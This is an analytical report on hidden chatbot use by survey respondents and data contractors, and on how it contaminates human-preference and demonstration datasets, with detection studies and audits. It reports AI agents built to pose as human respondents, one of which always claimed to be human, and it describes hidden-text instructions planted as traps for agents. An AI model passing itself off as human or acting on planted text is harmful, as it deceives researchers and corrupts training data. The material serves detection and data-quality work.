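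Both agents usually disclosed that they were AI when the survey asked about AI use. Perplexity did so in 27 of 28 completed surveys, and Claude correctly identified itself in 33 of 35. Westwood's program always claimed to be human when challenged. The prompts and software differed, so disclosure by a commercial agent under a short prompt offers little protection against someone who intends to deceive.

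*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest field test. The researchers tried 12 detection tests on 211 people who took a survey in person, and kept the five that people rarely failed and agents often failed. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% among MTurk workers recruited through the company CloudResearch. The Prolific share did not differ significantly from the in-person share.

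The team also asked outside experts to build agents that could pass the tests. Six experts who did not know the tests all failed. Another, who knew the tests and could practise on the survey, built an agent that was never detected, but each run cost $6.23 when participants earned $1. At that cost, people are unlikely to use undetected agents to earn money from surveys at present. The tests may still miss people who consult a model about their own answers.

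A study led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), found lower rates. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 suppliers and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Prolific paid for the study and supplied the detector. It has not released the detector to outside researchers, so Westwood says nobody can verify the result.

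The MTurk estimates of 84%, 41% and 16% come from different samples and measure different behavior. Xu and Malkin's rule flags anyone who repeatedly pastes outside text, while the other two studies tested for software that completes the survey. None of the three figures is a general rate of model use on MTurk, but each is well above the figures for the other platforms in the same study. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026, so its figures are now more relevant to past datasets than to future ones.

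### From written answers to preference labels

The estimates apply most directly to the parts of preference data that people write, such as demonstrations, prompts and the reasons some developers collect with each label.

A search found no field measurements of hidden model use in label-only or comparison tasks, such as choosing between A and B. Any rate for preference labels must therefore be inferred from other kinds of work, which is not straightforward because the effort a chatbot saves differs between the tasks.

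A rater who only wants to finish quickly has little reason to use a chatbot, because clicking without reading takes about a second, while a chatbot has to be given the prompt and both responses before it can reply. The rater has more reason to use one when the responses are long or technical and the developer checks the labels, because careless clicking can then cost the rater money. Reading two 500-word responses at 250 words a minute takes about four minutes, which is as long as Veselovsky and colleagues expected their MTurk summary task to take.

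Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice comprehension question that three current chatbots answered correctly. Only 67% of the 46 suspected model users got it right, compared with 91% of the other participants. If the suspected users' chatbots would also have answered correctly, at least 15 of the 46 did not use a chatbot's answer to that question. Xu and Malkin suspect that some people had a model write the open-ended answers and then clicked through the rest carelessly.

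Similarly, the responses flagged by Gordon's team's detector showed poor comprehension, while the chatbots the team tested outperformed people on nearly all measures. Gordon thinks the flagged responses came from older scripted bots. Neither study isolates the effect of tasks that require only clicking, and the difference between platforms could also explain Xu and Malkin's result. Still, a high rate of model use in writing tasks does not show that the rate is equally high in labelling.

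Raters who copy a language model affect a reward model very differently from raters who guess. In the earlier example, people choose the long answer A 40% of the time and the language model chooses it 90% of the time. If 84% of the labels came from raters who copied the language model, A would win about 82% of the recorded comparisons. If the same raters clicked at random, A would win about 48%, and B would still be slightly ahead. At the 8% rate from Prolific, even consistent copying would raise A's share only to 44%. Careless clicking may not be random, though. A rater who always picks the first or the longer response adds a bias without using a chatbot.

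Suspect respondents can shift the average answer to a closed question, as Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found when they asked participants to rate how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Participants who failed the detection tests gave an average rating of 2.47, against 1.04 for those who passed. The MTurk average was 2.33. When the team removed the flagged responses, it fell to 1.22 and was no longer significantly different from the in-person group's average. The higher ratings could have come from AI agents, careless people, or people who use AI in surveys and see nothing wrong with it.

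Moving to labels also removes much of the evidence researchers use to detect AI use. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* explains that researchers used to ask for written justifications because bots could easily answer multiple-choice questions. A preference label has no text for a classifier to examine, and the rater has nothing to paste. A rater who copied both responses into a language model would still leave a trace, but one who took a screenshot might not. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues found that typing behaviour was the most effective single test, accounting for 37 of the 41 percentage points on MTurk, but it would be useless for labels because raters don't type them.

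Agents also weaken the argument from effort. Once a program can read the page and act on it, a worker can have it choose A or B as easily as have it write a paragraph. Workers' use of language models in label-only tasks may be low today, but it might not stay low.

The field studies also do not give a value of λ for a commercial laboratory. The difference between Prolific and MTurk shows how much recruitment and supervision can matter. Hidden use might be lower than Prolific's at a well-run supplier, and could be much higher at a badly run one that sets long, tedious comparisons.

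One of the detection tests would work even if raters typed nothing. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues placed transparent text on the page that only software could read, instructing a model to choose an unlikely option. A developer could hide a similar instruction in one of two candidate responses and check whether raters made the instructed choice more often than in an ordinary pair. This would detect raters who copied the response and its hidden text into a chatbot, if the chatbot obeyed the instruction. A screenshot would not capture the hidden text, so the test would give only a minimum estimate of chatbot use.

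## What workers, researchers and data companies report

Researchers and reporters have asked the people involved why workers used chatbots, since paste logs and text classifiers do not show this. The answers explain some of the use, but people who have broken a rule have a reason not to mention it.

### What crowdworkers admit

Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed around 800 people on Prolific for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), and 34% reported using language models on open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024), about two-thirds of participants said they had never done this, about a quarter said they sometimes did, and fewer than 10% said they did so very often.

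Respondents were describing their habits across many surveys, so the 34% is a share of people. The share of answers that a model influenced could be much lower. If the occasional users used a model for one answer in five and the frequent users for four in five, models would have contributed to about 12% of answers. That help can range from correcting a comma to writing the whole answer.

People most often said they used a model because they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also said they turned to one when the instructions were unclear. Newer Prolific members were more likely to report using a model, as were men, Black participants, Republicans and people with a college education. If these differences are real, model text replaces some groups' words more often than others', and a dataset could lose part of the variety its developers recruited for. But the differences may partly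 reflect who is willing to admit using a model. Zhang, Xu and Alvero promised participants that admitting it would not affect their eligibility for future studies. Still, many who said they never used models objected on moral grounds, for example that it would be cheating, and a user who shares that view might deny using one.

Schirra and colleagues interviewed 17 people who take part in online studies and, according to Xu and Malkin, found that they used models to polish their answers rather than create them. The study did not try to estimate how common this is, and 17 interviews are too few to establish it. Polishing is also easier to admit than having a model write the answer, since the person can still claim the opinion as their own.

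When workers use a language model to polish the written reason for a choice, this doesn't change the preference label, but a demonstration polished this way passes on some of that model's style to the model trained on it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) calls selective help with wording or translation "partial LLM mediation" and warns that researchers may mistake the result for purely human text.

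Using a model to write answers can also change their tone. Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared model-written answers with answers that people wrote before ChatGPT's release. The people used more concrete and emotional language, including more dehumanizing language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans, while the models' answers were consistently more neutral and abstract. The models wrote their answers in full, so a light edit would presumably change the tone less.

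Xu and Malkin's drone survey provides a rough check on honesty because it logged pastes and also asked participants whether they had used "an LLM or other AI to help you fill out this survey", with a note that the answer would not affect their pay. None of the 150 Prolific participants said yes, although the paste rule had flagged five of them. On MTurk, 19 of 49 said yes, while 41 either said yes or were flagged. The rule can flag people wrongly, and people who click at random will sometimes click yes, so neither count is exact. Still, fewer than half of the suspected users on either platform admitted it. People may find it easier to admit to a general habit, as a third of Zhang, Xu and Alvero's participants did, than to using a model on the survey they are being paid to complete.

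People can also overreport their chatbot use when doing so helps them qualify for a study. Data & Society's *Chatbots in Disguise* describes an interviewee who had said he used AI tools for mental health. After nearly 25 minutes of questioning, the researchers told him he would be paid either way, and he admitted that he didn't use the tools much.

### What researchers notice

*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that 155 researchers completed between August 2025 and March 2026. The team found many of them by emailing people who had recently published papers in computational linguistics. One hundred had run studies in which crowdworkers wrote free text, and 38 of those had used such studies to train machine learning models. Of the hundred, 44 said they had seen model-written answers.

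This figure is a share of researchers, so it is compatible with almost any rate of use among workers. If only 1% of workers left an obvious trace, a study with 100 workers would have about a 63% chance of including at least one of them. But researchers who saw nothing may not have looked. Among researchers with more than five years of crowdsourcing experience, 60% reported seeing model use, perhaps because they are better at spotting it or have run more studies. Velutharambath and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who consider model use a problem were more likely to take part.

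The 44 respondents mostly relied on impressions. The two most common signs, each named by 28, were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Nineteen mentioned answers that were too fluent or generic, and 14 mentioned close similarity between different workers' answers. Firmer evidence was less common. Fourteen had noticed formatting marks typical of chatbots, nine had heard about the AI use from the workers themselves, and five had used automated detectors.

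Signs like these mainly catch clumsy use. If a worker edits the chatbot's reply or asks it for a plainer style, the answer won't look AI-written. Speed may point to the wrong people, since the suspected users in Xu and Malkin's survey took somewhat longer than the others, and a very fast worker may just be clicking through. Two raters on that project also read the answers and judged whether they seemed AI-written. They did not suspect 11 of the 46 participants flagged by logs or admissions, and they suspected six others whom neither had flagged.

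The 44 researchers also reported how they handled suspicious answers, and some did more than one thing. Of the 44, 56.8% excluded the answers, 27.3% kept them with a label, and 25% set them aside for separate analysis. Another 13.6% (six researchers) kept them without treating them any differently, so anyone who later uses their data may not know that it contains suspected model text. Researchers who exclude answers for being too fluent will also remove some answers by people who write fluently. Some researchers also acted against the workers: 38.6% rejected their submissions and the same share blocked them, while 29.5% took no action.

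Forty-one of the 44 had expected model use, and 31 of those had taken precautions, usually a warning (21) or attention checks (19). Westwood's agent passed attention checks almost every time. Of the ten who had expected model use but took no precautions, half didn't know what to do.

Few of the researchers connected the problem with training. Of the 127 who described its effects on research, 24 mentioned answers becoming more alike, and 12 mentioned the risk of training future systems on the data. One of them feared that "we might end up with aligning to a wrong target".

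Nine of the 155 researchers (5.8%) said they had used generative AI on parts of the survey. The instructions did not forbid it and the survey was unpaid, so they had little reason to hide it. The researchers disagreed about when it is acceptable for crowdworkers to use generative AI. Of the 120 who gave an opinion, 14 said it never is, while 22 named editing or grammar as an acceptable purpose. A worker who has a chatbot polish an answer may therefore not think it needs reporting.

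### Contractors who produce data for AI laboratories

The evidence closest to commercial RLHF comes from press reports about contractors whom data suppliers hire to write and judge text for AI laboratories. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* recounts a 2025 Inc. magazine report on internal documents from Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers. The documents concern Bulba Experts, a programme in which specialists were to help train Google's AI systems. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors flooded the programme with what the documents call spam, including gibberish, incorrect information and "GPT-generated thought processes". Supervisors were advised to check entries with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting ChatGPT text. Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers were paid anyway and that some came back after Scale caught them.

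A Scale spokesperson told Inc. that the story was full of inaccuracies, and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". The spokesperson was describing what reached Google and the former contractors were describing what people submitted, so both accounts could be true. "Spam" also covers both chatbot text and other worthless submissions, so it is a poor guide to how much of either there was. Scale also supplied raters for HelpSteer3-Preference, which was a separate project. The reports about the Google programme are therefore not evidence that the HelpSteer3-Preference labels are contaminated, but they are a good reason to ask for details of the safeguards used for that dataset.

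More recently, Cox (2026) reported for 404 Media, in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, that several OpenAI contractors had been fired for using AI. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, 404 Media reviewed internal files and interviewed three contractors, two of whom said that people had been fired for this reason. One said that colleagues used AI "all the time", and that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught". According to one document, some projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. People Matters' *OpenAI fires contractors for using AI to train AI models* says the work included judging the quality of ChatGPT's answers and noticing when the chatbot agreed too readily with users, which are the kinds of judgments that RLHF depends on.

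The files also describe how reviewers audit other contractors. Reviewers may not use AI detectors, which the guidelines call unreliable, or any AI of their own, including the writing assistant Grammarly and translation tools. They look for repetitive phrasing, heavy use of the em dash and unusually fast work, and judge the overall pattern. The guidelines tell them not to explain their suspicions, since contractors who know the signs can hide them more easily. Withholding the explanation also makes it hard for a wrongly accused contractor to respond.

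Except for speed, these signs appear only in written text, so reviewers can miss a contractor who copies a chatbot's choice between two responses but writes the comment unaided. They are more likely to catch one who chooses carefully and then has a chatbot rewrite the comment, even though that contractor's preference label is sound and the copied one may be wrong. Dismissals are therefore weak evidence of how many labels come from chatbots.

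One former contractor shared what they described as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. They admitted turning to AI for "a little boost" and said they felt no joy in the job. Two of 404 Media's sources had worked through Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers. A Mercor spokesperson said that its contracts strictly prohibit using LLMs to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI for a task. How often people break this rule without getting caught is unknown.

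Mercor also monitors its workers' computers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") (科技迷M, 2026) describes a former journalist, under the pseudonym Katya, who had to install monitoring software to take a job there. On her first project, she wrote example requests, ideal answers and lists of criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours, and the project ended within days, without warning. On her next project, she rated chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions, and she worked until she had to sleep. Monitoring software might detect a chatbot open on the same computer, but it would miss one on a phone.

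Working conditions can also give contractors a reason to take shortcuts. A contractor at another supplier told Bianet's *Humans in the machine* that the client had sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and that she was not paid for tasks that ran over. Neither she nor Katya said that she had used a chatbot, so their accounts help explain why contractors might be tempted to use one but do not show how many do.

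Workers can also take shortcuts without a chatbot. According to International Business Times, a contractor who had trained models for several firms told 404 Media that they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. This account is about choosing between answers, a task where clicking at random is quicker than consulting a chatbot.

Deliberately bad choices can also do less damage than copied ones. In the earlier example, people choose the long answer, A, 40% of the time. If contractors with the same preferences always pick the answer they like less, they choose A 60% of the time. When they supply 30% of the labels, A's recorded share is 46%, so B still wins. The same share of model labels made A the winner. To reverse the majority, the contractors would need to supply more than half of the labels.

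The cases that reach the press are not a random sample, because reporters hear from contractors who are willing to talk and see documents that somebody leaked or failed to protect. Business Insider could read dozens of Scale's project files because they were in public Google Docs, according to *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* (Ticong, 2025). Suppliers also have a commercial interest in presenting their data as human. But Andrew Gordon of the supplier Prolific, whose study found little sign of AI agents outside MTurk, told Retraction Watch that he would no longer feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

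Even a complete list of dismissals would not be enough to work out how many contractors use AI, because reviewers may catch only some of them. Suppose a supplier correctly dismisses 2% of its contractors for using AI. If its reviewers catch 80% of users, 2.5% of contractors use AI, but if they catch only 10%, the figure is 20%. A supplier could estimate the share its reviewers catch by secretly adding model-written work to the submissions they check.

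## Audits of instruction and dialogue datasets for hidden model text

Outsiders cannot inspect contractors' submissions to AI laboratories, but anyone can download the public datasets of example conversations and look for model text in them. Most of these datasets consist of demonstrations, which matter to preference data because they train the model that later writes the candidate responses. If ChatGPT wrote many of the demonstrations, both answers to the career prompt may be in ChatGPT's style, whichever one the rater prefers.

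Developers can also turn a demonstration into a comparison by recording it as the preferred response and a model's answer as the rejected one. The label then depends on the assumption that a person wrote the demonstration. If a contributor pasted it from ChatGPT, the pair would train the reward model to score ChatGPT's text above the other model's, even though no person had compared the two.

### Model text by design

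Some datasets openly include model text. The Decoder's *How ChatGPT data poisons open-source models* describes how Stanford researchers made the chatbot Alpaca in March 2023 by training Meta's LLaMA model on 52,000 examples that GPT-3.5 had generated. ShareGPT is a collection of conversations in which people wrote the requests and ChatGPT wrote the replies. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) lists the Alpaca data and ShareGPT as machine-generated data, which developers typically use to make small public models imitate ChatGPT.

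A developer who downloads either set knows that a model wrote the replies, but that knowledge can get lost as people combine and repackage datasets. For example, the OpenAssistant project trained one of its models on about 88,000 examples, about 30% of which came from two sources: the ShareGPT conversations used to train the chatbot Vicuna and a programming version of Alpaca. The team published this breakdown, but not every copy of such data records where each text came from. One public set, which includes conversations addressed to OpenAssistant by name, has four columns that hold the same text in different formats and none that identifies who or what wrote it.

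### What the makers of OpenAssistant and Dolly promised

LAION, a non-profit organisation, set up OpenAssistant to give researchers outside the large laboratories human data to train on. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a "human-generated, human-annotated" set of 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Over 13,500 volunteers contributed, taking the role of user or assistant. The team marks 8,576 of the messages as synthetic and calls the other 152,867 "human-submitted", a term that would also cover a reply that a volunteer pasted from ChatGPT.

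The project told volunteers in its guidelines not to copy and paste text from other sources, including ChatGPT, "without editing". Read literally, the rule allowed volunteers to submit edited ChatGPT replies. The team banned people it caught posting ChatGPT's replies, deleted their contributions, and removed messages with phrases such as "as a large language model". Volunteers could also vote down replies that looked generic. In describing these measures, the team does not say how many bans or deletions it made. It concedes that the measures cannot remove all ChatGPT text and that more filtering may be necessary.

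The volunteers were unpaid, but the site gave them points and ranked them on leaderboards. Replying as the assistant earned more points than writing a new request, and a reply could earn many more if other volunteers ranked it highly. Pasting from ChatGPT was therefore a quick way to climb the leaderboard if nobody noticed. Köpf and colleagues acknowledge that some users may have entered data by automated means. They also report that a small number of heavy users contributed a significant share of the data, so the share of model text could be much larger than the share of volunteers who broke the rule. OpenAssistant's description on the download page also calls the data "human-generated", but omits the warning about remaining ChatGPT text.

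Pasted replies also entered OpenAssistant's preference data directly. Volunteers ranked replies that other volunteers had submitted, and the team trained its reward models on those rankings. If 2% of replies came from ChatGPT, about 4% of randomly chosen pairs would set a ChatGPT reply against a human one. If the rankers liked ChatGPT's polish, their honest rankings would teach the reward model to favour it, and the dataset would record the result as a choice between two people's answers. (Köpf and colleagues suspect that ranking human replies, instead of their own model's, partly explains why RLHF helped their models less than it helped InstructGPT.)

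Databricks, which sells data software, trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca's data, but OpenAI's terms forbade using that data to build a competing product. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the company then held a contest in which its 5,000 employees wrote new examples. The resulting Dolly dataset has over 15,000 requests with answers, which Databricks dates to March and April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. According to VentureBeat's *Databricks releases Dolly 2.0*, the company called it the first open-source, "human-generated" instruction corpus of its kind.

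Databricks told employees not to use generative AI for requests or answers. The only web source it allowed was Wikipedia, and only for some categories. This rule is stricter than OpenAssistant's, but Databricks doesn't mention checking whether employees followed it in its description of the dataset. Databricks also kept the guidelines short so that people would complete more tasks, "possibly at the cost of rigorous compliance" with a detailed rubric.

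Dolly has at least been audited for quality. Cleanlab's *How to detect bad data in your instruction tuning dataset*, which demonstrates the company's software, reports that the dataset still contains a lot of bad data. *How to find issues in dolly-15k to improve LLM training*, posted by cmauck10 on the dataset's page, lists answers that are inaccurate, unhelpful or poorly written, and requests that are vague or incomplete. Such an audit could easily miss hidden model text, since a fluent ChatGPT answer is less likely to look badly written than one from an employee in a hurry.

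A search found no audit from 2026 or earlier that estimates how much hidden model text either dataset contains, although one may exist. The available audit methods all work less well on these two datasets than on ordinary prose.

### Searching for stock phrases

The simplest method is to search for wording that chatbots leave behind, such as a standard refusal or a remark about the task. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025) applied such search patterns to a benchmark for AI-text detectors and flagged 20,325 of its 56,000 entries. One pattern occurred in 94.7% of the texts from a version of Claude, while ChatGPT's texts in part of the benchmark produced very few matches. The number of matches therefore depends heavily on which model people used. The search can also miss a pasted answer if the volunteer deleted this wording first.

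A match also doesn't prove that a model wrote the text, particularly in OpenAssistant, where volunteers played the role of the assistant. Under the guidelines, they were to warn users with high-risk questions that "as a language model" the assistant could be wrong, and to tell users who insisted on a personal opinion that it had none. A volunteer who followed these instructions might well write "as a large language model", the phrase the team used to find pasted messages.

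The phrase "As a large language model" can be ambiguous, as one public conversation shows. A user asks the assistant for its favourite water Pokémon. The assistant opens with that phrase, says it has no favourites, and lists popular ones, crediting the gaming site GameRant. The opening is typical of ChatGPT, but the citation could equally have come from a person who looked up the answer.

Finding few matches for a phrase doesn't show that a dataset contains few pasted answers, because the project may have already deleted every message with that phrase and kept pasted answers without it. The OpenAssistant team also searched for references to a knowledge cutoff in September 2021. These are probably better evidence of model text, since a person has little reason to claim a knowledge cutoff except to imitate ChatGPT closely.

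### Trained detectors and the base rate

A trained detector can examine texts that contain no stock phrase, but when model text is rare, most of its flags can be wrong even if its error rates are low. Suppose that models wrote 20 of 1,000 demonstrations, and that a detector catches 90% of model texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. It will flag 18 of the 20 model texts and 49 of the 980 human texts, so only 18 of its 67 flags (27%) will be correct.

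More generally, let π be the share of texts that models wrote, s the share of model texts that the detector catches, and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The proportion of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

If π were 30%, close to some estimates for paid writing tasks, about 89% of the texts the same detector flagged would be model-written. A detector that works well on crowdworkers' summaries can therefore be wrong about most of the texts it flags in a dataset with less model text.

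Whether 27% precision is good enough depends on how the flags are used. A developer who deletes all 67 flagged texts keeps 931 human texts and only two model texts. That may be worthwhile, unless the 49 deleted human texts came mostly from one kind of writer. Using the same flags to ban contributors would be much harder to defend. An auditor who reported the share of flagged texts as the share of model text would get 6.7%, more than three times the true share of 2%.

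The correction for false alarms in the survey studies also works here if it allows for the model texts that the detector misses. The auditor subtracts f, the share of human texts wrongly flagged, from the share of all texts flagged, then divides by s − f, where s is the share of model texts flagged. In the example, (0.067 − 0.05)/(0.9 − 0.05) gives 0.02, the true share. But the correction requires an accurate value for f. If the auditor assumes 5% and the detector wrongly flags 6% of the human texts in this dataset, the estimate rises to about 3.2%. If the real rate is 3%, the estimate falls below zero.

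Current commercial detectors may do much better than the one in the example. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero; neither flagged any of the 200 human texts, and both identified every model text. Zero errors in 200 is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%. At that rate, the detector in the example would make about 15 false flags alongside its 18 correct ones. At 0.1%, it would make about one.

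The human texts in that test were research abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news articles, which are quite unlike demonstrations. In its guidelines, OpenAssistant asked volunteers for polite replies with paragraph breaks and no spelling mistakes, and for at least two common viewpoints when a user wanted an opinion. A volunteer who did all this would write rather like a chatbot, so the false-alarm rate for such replies could be well above that for news articles.

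*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) warns that detectors also struggle to tell fully model-written text from a person's own writing that a model has lightly polished. Volunteers writing in a second language may have had more reason than others to ask for this kind of help. If a developer deletes every flagged text, the dataset could lose more of these volunteers' opinions than other people's.

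### Duplicates, contributors and dates

Two people who paste from the same chatbot may submit similar answers, so an auditor can look for close matches between contributors. Some matches in Dolly would be innocent, because employees copied reference passages from Wikipedia and, halfway through the project, Databricks let them rephrase and answer colleagues' questions. Similar answers to an open request, such as the one for career advice, would be more suspicious than similar answers to a factual question.

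OpenAssistant publishes a user identifier with each message, so an auditor can also pool the evidence about each contributor. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of human messages, it should flag two or three of 50 messages from an honest volunteer. Forty flags would be a strong reason for suspicion but not proof, because a volunteer whose natural style triggers the detector will trigger it repeatedly. Dolly's published records do not identify contributors, so outsiders cannot do the same with its texts.

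Model text also differs from human text across large samples. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that model responses were on average three times as long as human ones and less varied in wording. An auditor could check whether responses in a dataset became longer and less varied after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) treats only datasets from before that month as human writing.

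Neither OpenAssistant nor Dolly offers such a baseline. Databricks employees wrote Dolly in spring 2023, and ChatGPT was already in wide use when OpenAssistant's volunteers were writing. OpenAssistant does record when users created each message, so an auditor could look for changes over time up to 12 April 2023, the last day this version covers. But the mix of volunteers may also have changed during that period, and the website did change. The page for writing replies also had a progress bar to encourage longer messages, so length is a poor sign of model use.

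A new group of writers could supply the missing baseline by answering a sample of the same requests under supervision, following the original guidelines. An auditor could then measure how often a detector wrongly flags text that people wrote in the role of an assistant. This baseline would be imperfect because the new writers, after years of using chatbots, may write differently from the volunteers of 2023.

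### What model-written demonstrations teach

Models trained on model-written demonstrations can score as well on standard tests as models trained on human-written ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on Unnatural Instructions, a somewhat noisy model-written dataset, gave results comparable to training on high-quality human-curated data. Hidden model text in a human dataset therefore doesn't necessarily lower a model's test scores, and good scores are not evidence that the dataset contains no model text.

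OpenAssistant's comparison gave mixed results. Köpf and colleagues trained the open model Falcon-40B on their top-ranked conversations alone, and separately on a blend of OpenAssistant with other data, including the Vicuna and programming examples. The model trained on the blend scored higher on OpenAI's evaluation suite (0.44 against 0.26) and on programming problems (0.13 against 0.09), but lower on a chatbot rating (1,053 against 1,192). The blend also contained Dolly and school mathematics, so these differences can't be attributed to model text alone. A cleaner experiment would keep the same requests, change only who wrote the answers, and compare how varied the resulting models' candidate responses are.

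Hidden model text could reduce variety even where it doesn't lower scores. When a model trains repeatedly on its own output, rare facts and styles tend to disappear first. In his course slides, Lambert calls this worry outdated and says that human data seed progress, which synthetic data then scale up. Even if he is right, hidden model text could do harm in the human portion, because developers use that portion to find what their models don't already produce.

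John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a different concern in a talk that The Decoder summarised, arguing that demonstrations can teach a model to guess. In his view, a model acquires facts in pretraining, and later training mostly teaches it how to use them. Suppose one demonstration asks for the genre of Star Wars and answers "Sci-Fi". A model that already has this fact learns to state facts it has. Another demonstration asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the model lacks that fact, training still makes the answer more likely. After many such examples, the model learns to answer whether or not it has the information. Demonstrations with wrong answers can have the opposite effect and teach a model to withhold facts it has.

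Schulman applied this argument to Alpaca. GPT-3.5 is much larger and has more knowledge than the LLaMA model behind Alpaca, so thousands of its correct answers may have contained facts that LLaMA lacked. He predicted that small models trained this way would invent facts more often. The Decoder reports no experiment that tested the prediction.

The argument depends on the gap in knowledge between the writer and the model, so it also applies to human writers. Schulman noted that the people who write demonstrations usually don't know which facts the model has learned. A Databricks employee copying from Wikipedia could supply as many unfamiliar facts as ChatGPT. Removing ChatGPT's text from a dataset would therefore not be enough to stop a model from learning to guess. By the same reasoning, answers written by the model being trained would carry little of this risk.

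Schulman's remedy is to add demonstrations that express uncertainty, question a false premise or admit an error, and then use reinforcement learning to teach the model when to do these things. If the developer uses RLHF, this second step depends on preference labels. Raters often lack the information to check a claim, and Schulman said RLHF rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". If the demonstrations have already taught the model to guess, both candidate responses may be confident guesses, with no "I don't know" for the rater to reward.

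## Experiments in which raters see a model's suggestion

Audits look for hidden model text, but in many annotation systems the developer openly shows raters a model's label, critique or draft and leaves the final decision to them. The dataset then correctly records a person's choice, but not how much the suggestion influenced it. Researchers can measure this influence by showing suggestions to some raters and withholding them from others.

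### What random assignment identifies

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara note in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) that a model's suggestion may anchor a rater's judgment, especially if the suggestion is plausible. A rater who sees "Suggested choice: B" above the two answers to the career prompt can easily find a reason to agree, because both answers are plausible and no fact settles which is better.

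Comparing raters who choose to use suggestions with raters who don't would not measure this pull. People who want help may have less experience or harder items, and their labels might differ anyway. If chance decides who sees a suggestion, the two groups will on average have the same experience, tastes and items. Let Y₁ be the label a rater would give with the suggestion and Y₀ the label the same rater would give without it. Nobody can observe both, but the average label in the group with suggestions minus the average in the group without them estimates the average of Y₁ − Y₀. If 60% of unassisted raters choose B and 75% of assisted raters do, the suggestion added about 15 points. (Months of chatbot use affect both groups equally, so this comparison can't detect slower changes in raters' standards.)

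Anchoring may not account for all 15 points. A suggestion can also alert raters to an error they would have missed, or lead them to stop reading early. To isolate anchoring, a researcher could choose at random which answer the suggestion names, so that it carries no information about quality.

### Tagging conversations with a model's tags in view

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara ran a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators recruited on Prolific labelled excerpts from recorded group conversations. People in New York had discussed COVID-19 and their vaccination decisions, and people in Boston had discussed problems in marginalised communities. For each excerpt, annotators ticked every theme that applied, from a list of 20 for New York and 41 for Boston. Five annotators labelled each of 200 excerpts per city in every condition, which produced over 7,000 annotations.

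The control group saw only the excerpt. A second group also saw a list headed "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that the tags came from AI. A fourth group saw a form with the suggested tags already highlighted. GPT-4 produced these suggestions. The team repeated the condition that showed the list without the note, once with suggestions from Llama 3.1 and once with GPT-4 on the Boston excerpts. Each annotator took part in only one condition, so nobody in the control group had already seen the suggestions. The comparison is sound as long as the condition an annotator ended up in was unrelated to how they would label.

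The task differs from choosing between two responses, but it also has several defensible answers, and agreement among unassisted annotators was only low or medium. The next table gives the average share of the suggested tags that the annotators also applied, by how many of the five had to agree. The first row uses GPT-4's tags, which the control group never saw.

| New York excerpts | At least 3 of 5 | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 |
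|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No suggestion | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-4 suggestions, three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% |
| Llama suggestions, plain list | 65% | 53% | 30% |

Annotators found the tags about as helpful when told that AI had produced them, and they still adopted them at a high rate. Unanimous agreement was most common with the highlighted form, at 38% compared with 8% in the control group.

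Majority voting magnifies the change in individual decisions. If each of five annotators independently ticked a given tag 45% of the time, at least three would tick it 41% of the time. If suggestions raised the individual rate to 70%, a majority would tick it 84% of the time. An annotator would reach 70% by adopting the suggestion outright in 45% of decisions and judging unaided in the rest, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.45 on these tags. This estimate is rough because it treats all tags as equally easy to accept. Still, a developer who keeps chatbots away from raters but shows them a model's suggestions could end up with labels that the model has heavily influenced.

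The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude from the conversations. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, which made this the rarest of the internal motivations. Annotators who saw GPT-4's plain list found 19, which tied it for second most common.

Annotators weren't faster with the suggestions. They spent an average of 54 seconds on a New York excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's. Part of the increase may come from an extra question in which assisted annotators rated the suggestions, so the experiment doesn't establish that suggestions slow people down.

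Assisted raters in New York felt more confident in their answers and thought they understood both the task and the community better. The Boston results were similar, though not on every measure. But the failure rate on test questions was 11.6% overall and did not differ significantly between the New York conditions. These questions used excerpts on which nearly everyone had agreed beforehand, so they could reveal only serious misunderstandings. Raters' confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether their labels are independent, and a developer who gave more weight to confident raters might increase the model's influence.

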